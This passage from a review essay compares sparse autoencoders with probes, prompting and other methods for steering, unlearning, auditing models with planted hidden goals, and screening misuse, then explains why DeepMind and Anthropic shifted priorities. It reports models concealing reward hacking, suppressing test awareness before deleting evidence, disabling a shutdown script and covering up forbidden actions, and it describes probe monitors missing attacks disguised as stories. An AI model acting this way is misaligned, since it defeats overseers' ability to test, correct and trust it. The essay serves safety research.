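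Marks proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones the classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar, in which an AI model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task and the researchers dropped the least relevant. In this small sample, dropping them raised the AUROC on shifted inputs on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but these gains were much smaller than the losses the shift had caused.

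Marks also argued that people were drawing the wrong lesson from the losses. When an obvious method from outside interpretability wins, they should lower their estimate of the value of interpretability as a whole, because the task turned out not to need it. Marks counts a linear probe as such a method if people use it only as a classifier and never study the direction it finds. When someone discovers a simple method that matches an earlier SAE success, that success becomes somewhat weaker evidence for SAEs, and tasks that need interpretability turn out to be somewhat rarer than they seemed. Other evidence, such as poor reconstruction, counts against SAEs in particular.

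If Marks is right, moving money from SAEs to another way of decomposing activations would be the wrong response to DeepMind's result, since a plain classifier had already solved the problem. A funder who counts probes as interpretability would instead see the result as a reason to shift money within the field.

Marks thinks interpretability is mostly valuable in cases where no available data isolates the behaviour of concern. For example, a model might tell people either what it believes or what they already believe. Both habits produce the same answer whenever people are right, so it may be difficult to collect examples that separate them. Another commenter doubted that this would come up often if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. The two disagree about how often good labels are unobtainable, and the probing experiments provide no evidence on this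 because they all started with labels.

### Steering with AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The 500 concepts for each layer came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. Methods that learn from labels were trained on 144 examples per concept, written mostly by another language model at a cost of less than one cent.

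In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method tries to work the concept into its answers. A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how relevant it is to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A model that writes fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge when asked for a recipe therefore scores zero.

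| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Difference in means produces a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the paper, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model toward it.

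On detection, most of the SAE's deficit came from latents that did not match their descriptions. Using the labelled examples to choose different latents raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues accepted that the mismatch was partly due to the automatic descriptions, which tend to capture individual words and miss broader ideas. But even the better latents barely beat a classifier that only counted words, so this was a weak test of whether a method can recognise an abstract concept.

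Using labels to choose SAE latents did not improve steering. The latents that detect a concept best are evidently not the ones that best make a model write about it. Similarly, the linear probe had nearly the best detection score but one of the worst steering scores. SAEs steered worse than difference in means, but that gap was small compared with how far both trailed prompting. The paper's title singles out SAEs, but almost every method that steers with a single direction scored poorly.

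Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference in means, although they had done better in Anthropic's case studies on Claude 3 Sonnet. One likely reason is that the case studies used very few examples, but the models and steering methods also differed.

Prompting also had a natural advantage, because chat models can add a topic to an answer when asked. Prompts can't replace steering in some safety uses. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, a prompt telling the model to ignore the test would have revealed that it was being tested. AxBench supports using a prompt wherever one works, but it provides little evidence about cases like this.

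### Choosing latents that steer

A latent may respond to a concept without making the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, described a latent that responds to the word "primary". When they turned it up, the model began to repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". When they turned up a different latent that promotes words about hair, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

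Arad and colleagues devised an output score to find latents of the second kind. They first use the model's own output weights to list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most promotes. They then give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," turn the latent up strongly and look at the highest-ranked token on the list. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, the output score is the increase in

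(1 − r/V) p

compared with the normal model. Scoring a latent takes about six seconds and needs no labelled data, which preserves the main attraction of SAEs. The group then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B and kept only latents with high output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
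| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means, from AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, from AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but the filter produced only part of it. At layer 31 the score rose by 0.330, and three quarters of that rise was present before filtering. At layer 20 the filter accounted for about 70% of the rise. The repeat used newly sampled instructions and a different judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and either change could have raised the scores. The group did not rerun the other methods under the new conditions, so these results don't show how much those methods' scores would have risen too.

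The filter also makes the test easier for sparse autoencoders. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so removing a latent also removes its concept from the sparse autoencoder's score, while the scores for the other methods still cover the full set. In a separate sample of latents, a threshold of only 0.01 excluded about 60%. A user who wanted one of the excluded concepts would have to find another latent or use another method.

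Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions of the latents with tags that users had given to posts on 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A latent matched the tag "baseball" if it was active on most posts about baseball and few others. They excluded tags with too few posts and latents with very low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and then searched for the best steering strength for each latent. They present this last step as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had also chosen the strength separately for each concept.

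On several forums, the selected latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. For example, when the researchers amplified a latent for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user to drink responsibly. The steering results are good evidence that the original descriptions had limited SAEs' performance. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen scored 100 random latents with the original descriptions and got results largely consistent with AxBench's. The improvement therefore came mainly from the choice of latents and labels rather than more lenient judging.

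The claim in the paper's subtitle, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, is true of the difference-in-means score in AxBench but not of prompting. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, so some of the new concepts were probably easier. LoRA's score came from AxBench's concepts, while the SAE's came from the 50 best matches on each forum. The method also now needed labelled posts, which someone could equally have used to train a steering vector or a LoRA adapter. The researchers could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it, and they regard steering with latents as "controlled" damage to the model that makes it less useful in production.

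More recent papers suggest that choosing and tuning latents remains laborious. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), Khan, Channawar and colleagues note that each latent still needs its own search for a suitable steering strength. They can partly predict from an SAE's weights which latents will be hard to steer with, but the prediction is much weaker in later layers.

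The replies show that AxBench understated how well SAEs can steer, because many of the latents it used had misleading descriptions or little effect on the output. They do not overturn its main practical conclusion that prompting a model to write about a topic works better than steering it.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning means making a model lose particular knowledge while it keeps its other abilities. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for Gemma 2B.

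The researchers began with a single latent that responded to text about evolution and natural selection. Setting it to zero made no noticeable difference. When they set it to about −20 wherever it was active, the model changed its answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. It had given the right option a probability above 99%, and now it was equally confident in a wrong one. This worked in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer options and did almost no damage elsewhere. But it is debatable whether this counts as unlearning, because a model that had forgotten the answer should have been guessing.

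In their main comparison, Farrell and colleagues tried to remove knowledge from Gemma 2 2B by changing 10, 20 or 50 SAE latents at once. They compared this with RMU, an established fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's activations on text about the unwanted subject and preserves them on other text. The two methods removed similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method caused more errors on unrelated questions, such as those about history and geography, but it seemed to do less damage to the model's predictions of ordinary web text. RMU also biased Gemma 2B towards option A, which it chose on 62% of questions after the treatment, up from 25%. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs would need to improve considerably to compete, although SAEs didn't do worse on every measure.

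Another experiment tested whether the meaning of the latents mattered. It used the same latents to decide when to intervene, but pushed the activations in random directions. Unlearning became much worse in Gemma 2 2B, as expected if the latents' own directions mattered. In Gemma 2B it worked just as well, which suggests that any large disturbance at the right moment was enough.

Later work has built on this difference between knowing when to intervene and knowing what to change. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) studied models that generate images. SAEs reliably found the parts of an image that contained an unwanted object, such as a horse, but editing the latents often produced severe visual flaws. Results were cleaner when the researchers used the SAE only to locate the object and replaced the activations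 there with others from the same image. This method scored up to 95.33% on a standard benchmark, almost four points above the best earlier method that used SAEs to remove objects.

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to language models. Its method uses a linear classifier trained on SAE latents to detect when a model is about to use forbidden knowledge, and then replaces the answer with "I don't know." On questions about cyberattacks, this suppressed more knowledge than RMU and three other methods that change a model's weights, while accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge stayed within 1% of the original model's.

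Li and colleagues prove that if the replacement answer never leaks anything, the expected leakage is at most the detector's miss rate times the worst possible leak. If the detector misses 2% of forbidden cases, for example, the expected leakage is at most 2% of the maximum. This turns unlearning into a detection problem, and linear probes have done better than SAEs on problems of that kind. The four rival methods all edit weights, so beating them shows that intervening selectively helps, but not that the detector needs an SAE. A linear probe on the raw activations could trigger the same replacement answer. The knowledge also remains in the model, so the method protects only systems whose operator controls how people use them.

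### What the comparisons establish for each task

The evidence for simpler methods is strongest in probing. Across more than 600 concepts, no group found that SAE probes beat well-built baselines on average. These studies are less independent than they look. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both DeepMind's experiment and the one with 113 datasets, and all the studies relied mainly on Gemma 2 models with the same family of SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on Llama 3.1 8B, and AxBench came from a separate group at Stanford. A linear probe is the better starting point for anyone who has labelled examples of what they want to detect. The result doesn't extend to problems nobody has thought to label, where researchers may still use SAEs to form hypotheses.

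Prompting is clearly better than SAE steering at introducing a topic, but how SAEs rank against other steering methods is unsettled. Arad and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen, took most of the scores for other methods from AxBench. Testing difference in means, LoRA and well-chosen SAE latents on the same concepts with the same judge would settle much of the dispute. It would cost little, since Arad and colleagues paid $65 to have their SAE answers judged.

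For unlearning, editing a model through sparse autoencoder latents has tended to cause at least as much collateral damage as fine-tuning. Using the latents only as a trigger works much better, but has not yet been shown to outperform a trigger built from a linear probe.

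## Which interpretability methods have proved useful in safety work?

Most of the tests in which SAEs did worse than other methods started with a concept researchers had already named. A safety team examining a new model may not know whether anything is wrong with it, or what. Since 2025, researchers have also tried SAEs and competing methods on this harder problem, first on models in which they had planted flaws and then on commercial models.

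### The auditing game

In March 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The researchers had trained the model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Reward models score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They first trained it on synthetic documents that described 52 biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited 47 of these biases. The model also exploited the five they had held back, so it had apparently learned a general goal and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it to resist interrogation, after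 which it almost never confessed.

In the original game, some teams had SAEs and others did not. Most teams found the goal, and a team with SAEs won. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours that the winning team's one member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Those colleagues formed a separate team, which did less well. There were too few teams to separate the effect of SAEs from the skill of the people using them.

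The investigators also had a dataset containing the documents used to plant the goal, which made up a small fraction of it. Some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate semantic search, which finds text by its meaning rather than its exact words. For example, an investigator could find a latent that is active on an odd answer and then look up the documents that activate it. Such methods should be judged here by whether they outperform ordinary semantic search. It is unclear whether either approach would work on a goal that arose by accident, since the training data might contain no document describing it.

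Some methods that used only the model's text also worked in the original game. When investigators had the model continue a passage about an assistant with strange habits, 11.4% of its continuations revealed something about reward model biases, compared with 1.2% of samples when they had it write the user's side of a conversation. Even at the lower rate, a thousand samples would contain about 12 clues.

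Neither method worked on the replica, so Sheshadri and colleagues turned to an SAE. They added up each latent's activity at the start of the model's replies and examined the 20 most active latents. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places, and also on the synthetic documents. In the original Llama model, however, this latent responded mostly to chemistry and technology, so its usual description would not have pointed to the goal. The researchers already knew the goal and were unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that did not. The result is still encouraging in that this SAE, unlike the one in the original game, had not been trained on the synthetic documents.

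### A larger test with planted behaviours

One goal and four teams are a small sample. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalties, using four training methods for each. The resulting 56 models were all trained not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits. After each audit, the agent could submit up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if any described the planted behaviour.

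An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools, which did not use the model's internals, raised this above 50%. In these tools, a second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them on the model under investigation and returned the results. Of the tools that did use internals, the best were activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped less.

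SAEs did make the difference in one case. Some models subtly argued against regulating AI when a conversation turned to policy, and the chat-only agent never found this behaviour in one group of them. The SAE tool listed the latents that were most active across 50 generic prompts, including some for AI governance and regulatory frameworks, which led the agent to ask the right questions. An SAE can reveal a subject that an investigator would not have thought to raise, as supporters of SAEs had hoped, but this happened only occasionally across the benchmark.

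Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to use good evidence. Some tools reliably produced clues when the researchers tested them alone, yet did not help the agent. It would use an effective tool five or ten times and then go back to chatting, follow false leads, or see the planted behaviour and fail to recognise it as the answer. Long lists of latents were a particular problem because the agent had to decide which ones mattered without knowing what it was looking for. A skilled person might do better, as the winner of the auditing game had.

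Planted behaviours may also be easier to find in activations than natural ones. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on narrow data leaves clear traces of the data's subject in a model's activations, and that mixing in ordinary training text mostly removes them. If AuditBench's models carry such traces, tools that read activations should have had an advantage, which makes the SAEs' modest results more discouraging. The natural language autoencoder, a newer method that describes activations in words, has since helped AI agents investigate the original game's model without access to the data used to plant its goal.

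### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Nobody had planted the problem in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes a longer investigation than the usual account does, with a larger role for SAEs. In the usual account, a simple steering vector suppressed the model's awareness of tests and raised misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%.

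Anthropic first compared versions of the model from different stages of training and found four SAE latents that had become more active on alignment tests as training went on. Their labels included "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities", which suggested that the model increasingly treated the tests as artificial. The team added six more latents that seemed related to recognizing tests as artificial, and four steering vectors made from pairs of prompts. They made one vector by subtracting the activations on "The following is a real scenario." from those on "The following is a fictional scenario."

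They then suppressed each of the 14 directions in turn while the model responded to 100 test scenarios. In one scenario, an AI that had leaked company techniques to students had a chance to delete the evidence. Without steering, the model said more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention this possibility less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% at most, and for most directions it was zero or 1–5%. The familiar 8% figure is therefore the top of a range, and someone who had to choose one direction in advance should expect a smaller effect.

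As a control, the team suppressed ten random SAE latents at the same strength as the chosen ones. This produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that disturbing the model is not enough by itself to make it misbehave. The control doesn't rule out subtler side effects. In the leak scenario, the steered model deleted the files without any of the reasoning that usually accompanies such behaviour, and Anthropic thought steering might have damaged its reasoning somewhat.

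The effect also depended on the test. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, or one to a few cases. On a test of financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the first set of scenarios and more than 40% of the sabotage ones, so Sonnet 4.5 did better than its predecessor even with its awareness suppressed. These results were more useful to Anthropic than the 0% score alone. It concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also become better behaved.

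Nanda (2025) said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that ambitious reverse engineering had been useless for this audit. The SAE latents did no better than the vectors made from prompt pairs, though they took far more resources to produce. But the comparison was loose, because Anthropic scaled the latents' directions to a common length without doing the same for the prompt vectors, and tuned the steering strengths by hand. In another test, which used longer conversations, steering with either the latent for fake or suspicious content or the vector for fictional scenarios increased several kinds of concerning behaviour.

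SAEs also showed that the model's awareness of tests had grown during training. A steering vector could have measured this growth, but only after someone thought to look for it. Reading the model's text was an easier way to notice in this case, because it usually mentioned a suspected test. SAEs would have been more valuable if the text had not mentioned it.

Steering may also work less well on later models. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on the next year's release, notes that steering made that model mention tests less often but had little effect on its unstated awareness of being tested. If so, an auditor could see fewer remarks about testing and wrongly conclude that the model had stopped suspecting a test.

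### System cards and investigations in 2026

Anthropic continued to use SAEs after other laboratories had cut back. Its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describes a typical investigation. Researchers find a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, look for important latents that were active in it, and use those latents as probes to search other transcripts. To explain the behaviour, they may also trace how the latents influence one another.

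Anthropic automated part of this work for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, part of an online digest of the model's system card, a pipeline regularly sampled training transcripts and monitored latents for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the digest, lists latents with labels such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The SAE was trained on activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

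The safety team did adopt the tool, but found it unwieldy. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 1,000-token reply has 100,000 latent activations to examine, and many of the latents concern grammar or particular words. In the June update, researchers tried averaging the model's activations over a whole reply and training an SAE on the averages, which leaves about 100 active latents to read. In their example, the model got a number puzzle wrong. The ordinary latents were mostly about arithmetic, while the top latent from the averaged activations was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

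A judge model preferred the averaged latents as a description of the whole reply 77% of the time. They were worse for identifying a particular reply among ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary latents. Neither test measured whether auditors found more problems.

Some investigations have needed only a model's words and actions. Nanda's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would shut it down, as if to preserve itself. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Examining the activations would have taken more time and resources, and the prompt change had already provided direct support for the simple explanation.

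In October 2026 Anthropic assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its models, including one with Claude Mythos 5. It replayed the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at worrying rates, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic was cautious about what the result meant for the real world. The same difficulty arose in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, and a reliable way to suppress a model's awareness of tests would help in both cases.

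### Are SAEs better at discovery?

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to reconcile the successes and failures of SAEs. SAEs did well when the task was to find an unknown concept, but did worse than other methods when the researcher started with a concept and had to act on it, as in probing and steering. They attribute the weaker results to the information that SAEs discard and the strength of alternatives such as prompting. Few simple methods, however, can produce a list of candidate concepts.

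Hypothesis generation is one of the two main examples of success that Peng's group gives. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, such as news headlines, and looked for latents that predicted an outcome, such as how many readers clicked. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that SAEs beat the established methods for this task and were also faster and cheaper. This is a fair comparison on a discovery task, but the task is in social science, not AI safety. The other example is Anthropic's work on which concepts a model represents while it writes a poem or adds numbers. That work used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a later layer's activations from an earlier one's. Peng's group counts transcoders as SAEs.

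Most of the safety evidence fits the distinction between finding unknown concepts and detecting known ones. SAEs helped in the auditing game and helped identify latents that grew more active during Sonnet 4.5's training, but they did worse than linear probes when DeepMind's team already knew it was looking for harmful requests. The distinction also explains why one team could reasonably find SAEs disappointing while another kept using them.

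AuditBench is harder to reconcile with the claim that SAEs are especially good at discovery, because finding a planted behaviour is a discovery task and SAEs did worse at it than automatically generated prompts. In a smaller experiment that Nanda supervised, researchers taught models a secret word without showing them the word. SAEs could often recover it, but so could methods that used only the model's text. Peng's group is right that a probe cannot find an unknown concept, but an auditor can also discover things by asking the model many different questions.

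Flaws in datasets are an in-between case. DeepMind's team and Kantamneni's group each found one with an SAE, though Kantamneni's group could have used logistic regression instead. Both teams had two labelled groups of texts and wanted to know what separated them. An SAE may make the difference easier to read, but a classifier trained on the labels will detect it too. SAEs should have a larger advantage when there is no second group for comparison.

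The claim that SAEs are worse for known concepts also has exceptions. Peng's group acknowledged that selecting latents better has improved steering. Classifiers built on SAEs have done well at detecting personal information, although they lost on English-only data. When Anthropic monitors training transcripts, it looks for deception and reward hacking, which are known concepts. A team that already has an SAE can reuse its latents to detect such concepts without collecting labelled examples, so it may accept lower accuracy than a purpose-built probe would give.

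When the paper was published in 2026 at ICML, a major machine learning conference, its title no longer included "Not to Act on Known Concepts". Peng and colleagues now argue that SAEs are especially powerful for discovery, even if they may be less effective for known concepts. This softer claim fits the evidence better and gives funders a reason to support SAEs for finding hypotheses, as long as someone also tries inexpensive black-box methods on the same problem.

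### Linear probes as misuse monitors

Probes have the best-documented record of use in commercial products. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that checked for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, increased computation by 23.7%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced this extra computation by using a linear probe to screen every conversation and sending only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

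The probe needs little compute because it uses activations the model has already computed. In the team's example, a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model, with four billion parameters, would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe required some care. Each example has one label for the whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin innocently, and the monitor has to judge it as the model writes. The team therefore averaged the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. They then weighted the training error at each position t by

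wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

where zₜ is the averaged score. If the score is −3 during an innocent opening and 3 during the harmful part, two such positions get weights of about 0.002 and 0.998. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless without much penalty. On recorded attacks against Claude Sonnet 4, it did better than the smaller of two fine-tuned classifiers and almost as well as the larger one. It did flag more harmless scientific requests. Combining it with the larger classifier worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

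In December 2025 the team ran the full system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. The system used 3.5% as much compute as the team's version of the earlier system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1% of what is needed to run Claude Opus 4.

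The gain in security is less certain than the saving. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if attempts were independent, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The refusal rate also compares less favorably with that of the team's own version of the earlier system, which refused 0.073% of traffic, than with the 0.38% that Anthropic usually quotes for the original.

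Google has deployed probes too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed the monitors now used in Gemini. In these tests, a simple linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts because it averaged its score over every token. If 100 harmful tokens each score 5 and 900,000 harmless ones each score −1, the average is still about −1.

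The team selected a probe with a small neural network and an attention mechanism, which uses the highest score from any window of ten tokens. It missed only 3% of the long attacks. The team summarised performance with a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Monitor | Weighted error | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks rewritten as stories |
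|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
| Linear probe | 6.18% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

The selected probe was somewhat less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Sending Flash the 8% of requests with the least certain probe scores gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) similarly reports that probes matched or beat small language models used as monitors, and that combining probes with larger models gave the same performance for a half to a third of the cost.

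Even the selected probe missed over 40% of the attacks that a language model had disguised as stories. A linear probe was almost perfect in DeepMind's earlier experiment, but that did not show that a simple probe was ready for use.

It can also be unclear what a probe has learned. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns, in its review of earlier work, that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that a direction for compliance carried over to new scenarios but not to a different genre of compliance, and that refitting it on fine-tuned models did not help. Probe developers can therefore still benefit from tools that reveal accidental clues in their data, as SAEs have done.

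### How far each method has come

The table applies Casper's tiers to these cases. The grades are rough because several comparisons were loose and some tools work only in combination with others. Probes come closest to a net safety benefit because they make screening every conversation affordable, but the published results measure attacks caught in tests rather than harm prevented.

| Method | Use | Comparison made | Tier reached |
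|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Finding a planted goal in the auditing game | Teams with and without SAEs; one with them won | Toy demonstration |
| SAEs | Finding planted behaviours in AuditBench | Thirteen sets of tools; varied prompts did better | Toy demonstration |
| SAEs | Studying transcripts at Anthropic | Ordinary SAEs against averaged ones | Adopted, but useful engineering not shown |
| Steering vectors | Suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 | SAE latents, which did no better, and random latents | Useful engineering, on one model |
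| Linear probe with a larger classifier | Screening Claude traffic for weapons requests | Fine-tuned classifiers; similar or better detection at much lower cost | Useful engineering |
| Attention-based probe | Detecting requests for cyberattacks on Gemini | Simpler probes and language models; nearly as accurate as the best model and far cheaper | Useful engineering |

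## Why did the laboratories change direction, and what does that tell an outsider?

Two of the teams that had invested most heavily in SAEs announced changes of direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its SAE research in March 2025, and in December 2025 it announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. Anthropic's team announced a move towards near-term safety work on 3 December 2026. Both teams kept much of what they seemed to be abandoning, and their reasons differed, so the changes may not be the verdict on the methods that an outside funder could take them for.

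### DeepMind cuts back its SAE research

DeepMind's experiment on harmful requests prompted the first decision, but Smith and colleagues based it on a wider pattern. They thought one negative result meant little, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs. But if SAEs were a big step forward, researchers should have easily found convincing tasks on which they beat the alternatives. The few successes with clear comparisons mostly involved simple concepts, such as whether a piece of text is a regular expression, a search pattern used by programmers.

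The team had also lost confidence that latents would capture a model's true concepts. Anyone could type a sentence into Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, and find that many of the active latents did not fit a clear description. Weak activations often made no sense. Some latents suffered from feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stays inactive on some examples because a more specific latent activates instead. The researchers were not even sure that a set of true concepts exists, and they were similarly pessimistic about transcoders and other methods related to SAEs.

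Their announcement said they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and that "SAEs will remain a tool in our toolkit". They wanted researchers to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They still supported using SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour, finding more efficient ways to train them, and studying why they did badly on downstream tasks. One encouraging sign was that the Matryoshka SAE had reduced feature absorption with a fairly small change to the training loss.

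The team also said it might return if an important and tractable research question came up, or if there was significant progress on the core problems. In the meantime, it planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before they answer, and how models differ from one another.

### DeepMind turns to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, the team announced that it would start from safety problems and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety goal on future ones. It had previously pursued reverse engineering, hoping this would eventually help with safety.

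Google DeepMind said it changed direction partly because AI had advanced quickly, so safety researchers could now study problems they had only theorised about, such as models recognising tests. It also said the field's useful results had come from partial explanations, which suggested that researchers should not aim for complete ones. The team now thought it had made significant tactical errors with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024. In the six months after Bricken and colleagues published their study of a one-layer model, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any given activation readable, because it did not know how a lower reconstruction error related to what SAEs could do.

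The team wanted reverse engineering to continue as "one bet among many, not the dominant paradigm", and said it would welcome a complex method from that tradition if it verifiably worked. It remained enthusiastic about testing SAEs in auditing games and considered developing new methods a high priority. It acknowledged that, in a strictly technical sense, it was giving up on complete reverse engineering, but it was still trying to make advanced AI safe and thought it now had a better route.

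### Anthropic sets new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had also spent years trying to break models into understandable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards monitoring misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

One reason was that reading a model's text might become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a model's thinking stays in its activations, monitors will have to read the activations.

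Another reason was a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation had influenced it. Lindsey considered these natural questions for interpretability, and the team had already put considerable effort into such investigations.

The team needs these tools to be more reliable than they are. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, reports that Anthropic does not yet consider methods that read activations reliable enough to be a main line of defence, although they can catch problems that other monitoring misses. Anthropic's spending on these methods is therefore much stronger evidence that it wants them to work than that they already do.

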